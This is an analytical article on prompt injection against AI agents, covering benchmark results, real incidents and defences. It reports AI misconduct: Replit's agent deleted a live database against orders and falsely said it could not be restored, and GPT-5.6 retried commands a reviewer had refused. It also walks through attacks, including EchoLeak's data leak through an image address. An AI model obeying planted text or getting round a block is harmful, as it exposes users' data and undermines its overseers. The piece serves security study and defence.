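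According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, the new model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

A model's score on this benchmark can change even when the model doesn't. When Opus 5 came out, its rate at 15 tries was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Opus 5's rate was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun testing models with a system that passes some requests to an older model. That system made little difference to the two Fable models' rates on this benchmark, so the new attacks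 probably explain most of the rise. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0 percent is half of Opus 5's original rate, but about a fifth of Opus 5's rate on the same version of the benchmark.

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks, plants instructions in material that an agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Astra's rate was 0.21 percent, one eighteenth of Sol's. The gap was smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Astra's rate at 15 tries was about a third of Sol's.

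The two tests use different scenarios and count success differently, so the improvements needn't match. But OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach, and a model may well improve most against the kind of attacker it trained against. Outside attacks are therefore better evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar attacks.

### An attacker trained on the test itself

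Anthropic warns in its document that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then ran it against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. This is an adaptive attack, although Shade had adapted to the scenarios and not to the newest models.

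Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded against models that reasoned before acting and ran without Anthropic's filters for injected text.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.68% | 9.70% | 0.3% |
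| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 90.93% | 86.87% | 19.47% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.50% | 2.25% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 2.09% | 6.04% | 0.28% |

The two coding rows use the same model, scenarios and number of attempts, but different attackers. Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the first attacker and failed more than nine times out of ten against the second. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is hard to attack, or only that the attacker was weak.

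The benchmark and the stronger coding test use very different attackers. The benchmark uses fixed attacks that people wrote for other models. In the coding test, the attacker, Shade, has practised on the exact test tasks and gets 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and against Opus 5 and Fable 5 in all 40.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, meaning that it gives the attacker advantages a real one would lack. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This argument is convincing for a private mailbox, where an attacker can't see the system prompt or the other emails. But it is less convincing for a popular coding agent, because an attacker can install the same product and practise on a public code repository before planting anything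 in it. The true risk to such an agent is probably well above the benchmark figure, but neither test measures by how much.

It is also hard to name a safest model. Sonnet 5 did best by a wide margin against both coding attackers and in the browser, but was over 30 times as likely as Fable 5.1 to fail when operating a computer. Reasoning before acting didn't consistently help. It cut Sonnet 5's failure rate against the stronger coding attacker from 40.30 to 19.47 percent, but Opus 5's rate was higher with reasoning (90.93 percent) than without (84.94 percent). In earlier system cards, some runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, an error that Gray Swan has since found and corrected.

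The browser test used 110 environments that Anthropic kept out of training. Professional testers first developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and these succeeded against Opus 5 in seven environments and against Fable 5.1 in ten. Earlier, at the launch of Opus 5, The Decoder reported zero successes in 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the problem might be solved. That result was for Anthropic's own software, and it is better evidence about the product than about the model, because no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the later test either once Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards.

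### When an older model answers

In the stronger coding test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier (a separate program that sorts requests) alongside Fable 5.1 to prevent people from using it for hacking, and when the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64 percent of the requests in the test, and roughly nine in ten of those must have ended in a successful attack.

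Fable 5.1 alone might not have scored zero, because the classifier didn't choose at random which requests to pass to Opus 4.8. It reacts to text that looks like hacking, and injected text that tries to compromise a coding agent often looks like that, so Opus 4.8 may have received the strongest attacks and Fable 5.1 the weakest. Shade had also trained against earlier Claude models, which would have prepared it better for Opus 4.8 than for Fable 5.1. The 2,826 failures are good evidence that Fable 5.1 is more resistant than Opus 4.8, but they don't show how it would have handled the requests passed to Opus 4.8.

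It makes no difference to a customer which model obeyed the attacker. A safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the agent made it easier for an outsider to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Older models also accounted for most of Fable 5.1's failures in two other tests. Against the first version of Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95 percent of the valid responses, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. In the browser test, an older model took over in only about 16 percent of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. On the public benchmark, however, Opus 4.8 took over in 23 percent of runs but accounted for only one of the five successful attacks.

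### From one try to two hundred

An attacker who can send one email can usually send fifteen. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5 on the public benchmark, p is 0.4 percent, and 15 tries should give 5.8 percent. Gray Swan measured 4.8 percent. The formula does worse as the number of tries grows:

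| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, public benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, public benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, first version of Shade | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
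| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

Rounding explains a little of this. For Fable 5.1, the published rate of 0.1 percent per try predicts 1.5 percent at 15 tries, but the measured figure is 1.0 percent. The underlying count was 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent, which predicts almost exactly 1.0 percent.

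The larger gaps arise because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent faces 100 scenarios. In ten of them, each try has a 40 percent chance of success, and in the other 90 no attack ever works. The average chance per try is 4 percent, so the formula predicts that ten tries will succeed in 33.5 percent of scenarios. The actual figure is 9.9 percent, which is nearly all of the ten weak scenarios, so further tries add almost nothing. If tries are independent, the average success rate cannot exceed the formula's prediction, whatever the mix of easy and hard scenarios.

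Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios against Opus 5 operating a computer, and 5 succeeded (0.18 percent). By the formula, about 30 percent of the scenarios should have contained at least one success, but all five successes came in a single scenario, or 7 percent of them. An operator whose use of the model resembles that scenario faces a higher risk than the average.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one try to the next. The benchmark's 15-try figures come from fixed attacks, so they only cover an attacker who keeps trying without improving.

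An attacker can also spread attempts across many people, as in Anthropic's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate, an average attack would succeed in fewer than one of them. But a sensible attacker would send an attack that had already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. If an attacker found one such text by practising on a similar assistant, and it also worked half the time in the real inboxes, it would succeed in about 500 of them.

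## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Tests such as Gray Swan's measure what attackers could do to an agent. It is harder to find out what they have done, because a victim may never learn that a planted sentence changed an assistant's behaviour. The public evidence comes from searches for planted text, flaws that researchers found in real products, and failures that involved no attacker.

### Planted text on the web

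*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest published count of injected instructions on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. They then reviewed the matches and discarded tutorials and news articles that only quoted the phrases. About 9,700 pages, or roughly one in 124,000, contained real instructions to AI systems. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 sites.

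Site owners had written 81 percent of the instructions in Common Crawl, and visitors' comments contained less than 2 percent. Some instructions had more than one aim:

| Aim of the planted text | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
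| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. Small open models followed the planted instructions in 4.2 percent of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6 percent. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it. These models had no tools and no private data, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent with access to a mailbox would respond to the same text.

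In April 2026, Google reported a similar mix from its search of Common Crawl. Its staff searched for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to favour one business over others, and a trap that sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

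Google also found that malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish the counts. The increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

### Advertising, scams and filter alarms

Some planted text reaches the assistant through the user's own click. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains both a summary request and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction therefore arrives as a user message, and it remains after the conversation ends if the assistant saves it.

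Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies among web addresses in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes the buttons easy to add. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that others had reported. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract based on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

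Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two clearly criminal campaigns. In one, attackers hid text in a fake documentation site to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. In the other, attackers set up a site that impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and included instructions for models to treat it as the official address.

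Zscaler tested 26 models on both sites. Four paid for the fake licence, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Two accepted the fake DeBank site in at least one test, but none did when the real site was available for comparison. These tests show that some models could fall for the scam, but they don't show the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler claims. The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received payments, all larger than the amount the site requested. The site also showed its payment demand to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

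Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), also from July, relies on alarms from the company's own filters. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1 percent of everything observed in May, while the rate for short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts more often contain web pages and documents, so Check Point says the rise is consistent with growing use of indirect injection. This is plausible, but Check Point didn't publish the number of prompts behind these rates. An alarm also doesn't show that a model obeyed the text or that the filter was right to flag it.

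Check Point concludes that these attacks have moved into "routine use", based partly on the count by Khodayari and colleagues. That count supports the claim for planted instructions in general but gives little support for theft, which made up only 13 of the 15,387 cases. Check Point also cites Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, which describes ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks reported its first observed case of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. These smaller collections are better evidence of criminal intent, but they can't show how common it is.

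Secondhand accounts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies, but the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, gives the figure as "over 50 companies". Another entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses, though Zscaler documented no loss by anyone using an agent.

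### EchoLeak

Researchers have shown much more serious attacks on products companies were already using. The best documented is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. One email from a stranger could make Copilot leak an employee's confidential files.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, so the researchers called the attack "zero-click". As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it, the attack worked as follows:

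1. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and its search placed the email in the context beside internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, and the details in it, to the attacker.

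Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps, and each had a gap. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the email was worded like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but missed one way of writing them. The program loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass the request on to an outside server. The attacker also included an instruction in the email for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

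Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), it tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, called the delay very long for a flaw of this kind and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings, which makes Copilot safer but less useful.

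Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to extract data from a production system. It showed that a single email could get through several layers of protection in a widely used product. However, the only known extraction was the researchers' own demonstration, and Microsoft said that no customer had been affected.

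A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A planted email could make the agent collect private details from the inbox and send them out by visiting a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so the victim's security logs might not record it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

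### When the program trusts the wrong source

Several flaws that researchers described in 2026 were in the software around the model. Check Point found two in Claude Code, which reads settings files from a project when a developer opens it. One let a planted settings file run an attacker's command as soon as the project opened. The other let an attacker route the developer's session through another server and capture the access keys. Anthropic has patched both.

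Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had a related weakness. In July, the company Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The assistant then read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar as if the user had asked. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking first.

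A model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented these attacks. In Claude Code, the surrounding program acted on the file before the model could judge it. In the browser, the model received what looked like a request from its user. An attack success rate measured on a model alone leaves out such flaws.

Criminals have used trusted files in real attacks, though not always against the person running the agent. Check Point reports that in a breach of several Mexican government agencies, the attacker put hacking instructions into the file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. The agent then followed them in each new session without another jailbreak. Text in the context helped cause confirmed harm in this case, but the attacker was the user and the victims were outsiders. Check Point also reports that a self-spreading program planted itself in Claude Code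 and other coding tools as it moved between machines.

### One edit to Grok's system prompt

Operators can cause harm with their own instructions, and their mistakes can reach far more people than one planted email. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

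xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Newsday, carrying an Associated Press report, attributes the change to an xAI employee. The company called it unauthorised and said that the employee had got round its usual review of prompt changes (*Bloomberg Law's Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches (2025)*). It reversed the edit and promised additional checks.

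The July failure is harder to trace to one cause. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's new system prompt included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". According to The Decoder, Grok had also been instructed to be "politically incorrect". On 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

xAI blamed a software update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company says that it removed the old code and restructured the system. But Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed, which told Grok not to fear offending people, appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Outsiders could therefore read the official system prompt and still not know everything that Grok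 had been told.

Musk gave two other explanations. He first said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. A few days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. Old instructions, users' provocation and the model's training could all have contributed. The May incident is better evidence of what a single edit can do, because the behaviour was so specific and xAI traced it to the edit.

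In February 2025, users reading Grok's prompt had found an earlier edit that told the model to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find such edits only if the published version is complete.

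### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

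The company acknowledged the deletion, so it almost certainly happened, but its cause is unclear. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. It may have lost track of the order during a long session, as coding agents do in tests, or given more weight to finishing its task. One case also can't show how often such agents disobey, because nobody reports the sessions in which an agent respects a freeze. But this case does show that only the order protected the database. Replit then changed what the agent could reach, so that the safety of a user's data would no longer depend on the agent's obedience.

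### Attacks that nobody sees

Grok's failures became known within hours because it posted them publicly. A theft from a private mailbox could go unnoticed indefinitely, especially if the planted text includes an instruction not to mention it, as the EchoLeak email did. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers, but that is reassuring only to the extent that its records would have revealed one.

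The web searches would also have missed EchoLeak, because Common Crawl contains no private email and the EchoLeak message avoided the obvious phrases the searches look for. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss disguised or non-English instructions, and that a hostile site could show its planted text only to AI agents. The searches are therefore good evidence that crude instructions are already common enough to find on the public web, but poor evidence about targeted attacks.

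Commercial interests also affect the record. Zscaler, Check Point, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the threats they describe, while companies with flawed products benefit when nobody finds a victim. Still, the shortage of confirmed thefts is some evidence that they were uncommon, at least until early 2026, because victims of large frauds tend to complain. Google, which has its own AI products to protect, also found little sign that criminals had adopted the best published methods. It expected attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents became more capable and attackers automated their work.

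None of these companies has published how many planted instructions its agents read or how many they followed, and a real-world success rate would require both numbers. An operator could begin to collect them by recording what outside text was in the context before each tool call. Someone would still have to work out whether the text had caused the call or the user had wanted it.

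## Which defences weaken injected text, and what do they cost?

An operator can try to stop the stranger's email by marking it as untrusted in the prompt, choosing a model trained to ignore planted instructions, running separate programs that check the email and the assistant's actions, or designing the application so that no email can cause the sales figures to leak. Stronger protection usually takes more computing or further limits what the assistant can do.

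### Markers and reminders in the prompt

The easiest defences to add only change the text around the email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and adds an instruction to the model to pay particular attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads "summarise the morning's mail" both before and after the stranger's paragraph.

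Either method adds a few tokens, and any operator can use it with any model. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. But when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including these two, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they reasoned that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on ordinary hardware can break it. Their success rates therefore apply to a determined attacker, not to the author of a typical planted web page.

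Stronger wording can also make a model slightly less likely to follow its real instructions, as it did for the open models that Zverev and colleagues tested. Still, most of the planted text researchers have found on the web is crude, and a marker that stops copied attacks is worth a few extra tokens. But an operator shouldn't treat the marker as a reason to give the assistant more power.

### Training the model on attacks

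StruQ, a method from 2024, gives the model a fixed format with one part for instructions and another for data. It trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to the same input, which contains injected text, and trains the model to prefer the reply that does the user's task over the one that follows the injected text.

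StruQ and SecAlign both change the model's weights, so an operator that rents a model through a public service can't apply them. StruQ's own test counted an attack as successful only if it made the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. A model could pass that test and still pick the wrong supplier because of a planted sentence. StruQ and a later version of SecAlign were among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Training on a fixed set of attacks may mostly teach a model to resist similar attacks.

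OpenAI tries to avoid this by training the attacker as well. In IH-Challenge, the attacker's weights had stayed the same while the defending model improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which both sides learn at once:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario and specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
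2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how a defending model responds, and revises it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defending model earns one if it resists and also completes its original task.
4. Training updates both sides, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as its opponents learn to resist the old ones.

In the email assistant example, GPT-Red would write the stranger's email, and the defending model would get a reward for producing the summary without forwarding anything. It would get no reward if it refused to read the mail. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and kept GPT-Red private.

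GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than most people. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios it had not trained on, rebuilt from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the human participants in 13 percent. It also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

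### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

In August 2026, OpenAI added GPT-Red results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). TechRepublic reports that about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In both tests the attacker controlled a single message. The indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, probably because an agent has to use what its tools return, while a model can usually ignore a user's attempt to cancel a rule without losing anything. In September, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.99 percent of the direct attacks, though OpenAI had also trained it against this kind of attacker.

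An older OpenAI test uses known attacks on search and function calls. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42, GPT-5.2 0.57, GPT-5.4 0.70 and Sol 0.91. OpenAI has used forerunners of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. Scores were already rising before then, so this training can't explain the whole improvement, but it may well explain much of it.

Some kinds of attack remain harder to resist than the average suggests. Fabricated reasoning, an attack found by an early version of GPT-Red, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the rate for Sol is "below 10%", a much weaker assurance than 0.05 percent.

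The clearest drawback is the amount of computing required. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs, which few other companies could afford. OpenAI reports that the training left normal capabilities unaffected and did not work by making the model refuse legitimate requests. That would improve on IH-Challenge, after which judges liked the model's ordinary replies slightly less. The best check would be independent tests of whether an agent still follows legitimate guidance in a document, because models trained to resist injection have failed such tests before.

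### Checks on what comes in and what goes out

A developer can also add checks around the model without changing it. Anthropic uses two. Its prompt injection probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode, now the default permission setting in Claude Code, combines the two. The stranger's email would have to get past the probes, and if the model then followed it, the call that sends the sales figures would have to get past the classifier.

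In September 2026, Anthropic published results with and without the probes for the stronger version of Shade in the 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. All the models in the table reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios beaten, no probes | Scenarios beaten, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
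| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, which is valuable against an attacker who gets one try. But an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, so the probes mainly delayed success. They would protect better if the application also limited repeated attempts, for example by suspending a session after several alarms.

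The probes helped Sonnet 5 much less than the other models. They cut the attack success rate to a fifth of its previous level against Opus 5, but only to four fifths against Sonnet 5. One possible reason is that only subtle attacks beat Sonnet 5, and these are also harder for a probe to detect. Two layers multiply each other's protection only if different attacks get past each one, so the second layer adds little when the same attacks get past both.

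When the models operated a computer through its screen, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1. Two of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded with them and two without.

Anthropic tested both checks together in the browser. Without them, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64 percent) succeeded against Fable 5.1. With auto mode on, none did in any of the 110 scenarios. Across all four models tested with auto mode, only one attempt succeeded, against Fable 5 after an older model had taken over the session. This is the best result for any of Anthropic's safeguards, but the testers had not adapted their attacks to auto mode, so an attacker who practised against the checks might do better. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.7 percent of scenarios, at the 95 percent confidence level.

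### False alarms and ignored refusals

Checks like these also stop some harmless work, and Anthropic's results don't include how often. Because real injections are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about one in 124,000 of the web pages they searched. Suppose an assistant reads similar pages and its probe wrongly flags one harmless page in 1,000. Even if the probe caught every real instruction, it would raise about 124 false alarms for each one. There would be fewer false alarms per real injection in an inbox that attackers target, but the operator would still have to decide what to do with a flagged email that the customer needs.

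A probe also has trouble with text that doesn't look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters on incoming text usually miss the most developed attacks, which now resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. In 2025, outside researchers reported a planted email that read like a follow-up to a staff meeting. It worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular request, which gave the assistant a lot of discretion by telling it to check every source that might supply information. To catch such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it would need. For example, if a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, the wording doesn't show whether that is true.

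A check on outgoing actions avoids part of this problem, because it can examine the payment instead of the email. But the agent also has to accept a refusal. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second model that reviews certain risky commands and can block them. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round such a refusal 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 percent of cases it exploited gaps in a deliberately misconfigured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. The program that runs the tools has to enforce the block so that the model can't argue or work its way around it.

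### CaMeL: separating the plan from the mail

All the defences so far depend on a model or classifier judging text correctly. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on a design by Willison in which one model plans and never reads untrusted text, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this design isn't enough, because the agent may choose the right tool and still pass it data that an attacker has manipulated, so CaMeL also tracks where every piece of data came from.

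Suppose the customer writes, "Send the sales figures to our accountant. Her address is in her last email." With CaMeL, the assistant would work as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python: find the accountant's last email, extract an address from it, fetch the sales figures, send them to that address.
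2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address as a value, and nothing the reading model writes goes back to the planning model as an instruction.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record its sources and who may read it. The address carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and the sales figures carry a list of permitted readers.
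5. Before the mail goes out, a policy, which is a set of rules written in advance, receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

If the email also tells the assistant to delete the customer's files, nothing happens, because the plan contains no such step. A stranger who poses as the accountant could still get the reading model to return the wrong address, but if that address isn't on the list of permitted readers for the sales figures, the policy blocks the call. The real accountant's address is on the list, so the same plan works when the email is genuine. If the customer had asked only for a summary, the plan would have contained no step for sending mail.

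*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, which restricts what a whole program may do on a computer. A sandbox that lets the assistant send mail allows both proper messages and ones that leak the sales figures. CaMeL checks each call separately, including where its data came from. It adds a layer around the model without retraining it, so companies can use it with models whose weights they can't access.

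### The tasks that CaMeL gives up

The planning model has to write its plan before anyone reads the mail, which works when the customer knows in advance what kind of action is needed. A request like "do what the landlord's email asks" fails because the plan would depend on an email the planning model isn't allowed to read. The customer would have to open the email and turn it into a precise request, which is much of the work they wanted to delegate.

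Few of AgentDojo's tasks require an agent to change its plan partway, so its results understate how many tasks an agent would fail with CaMeL. An operator can estimate this better by counting how many of its own customers' requests require such a change.

Someone also has to write the policies, and each new tool needs its own rules. If the list of people allowed to read the sales figures omits a new colleague, the assistant will refuse to send the figures to that colleague. If the list includes everyone in the customer's address book, an attacker who has taken over one contact's account can receive them.

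According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, even CaMeL's restricted form of Python makes it hard to check a plan before running it. For example, an error can change which steps a program runs, and whether the error occurs may depend on private data. An observer who sees which steps ran might then learn something about that data, even though no tool call contained it. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that plans can be checked before they run.

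CaMeL also trusts everything in the user's message. A "Summarize with AI" button like those Microsoft found puts a company's text in that message. The planning model would read the text as part of the user's request and could build the company's instruction into the plan. The reading model can still write a false or slanted summary while following the plan.

### Simpler restrictions after reading

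An operator can get part of this protection without an interpreter or tagged data. The common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding program limits what it can do next. The limit holds even if the text has completely taken over the model. For the email assistant, the main options are:

| Restriction | How it would work | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the actions first | The assistant lists its tool calls before opening any mail, and the program allows no others | Help that depends on what the emails turn out to contain |
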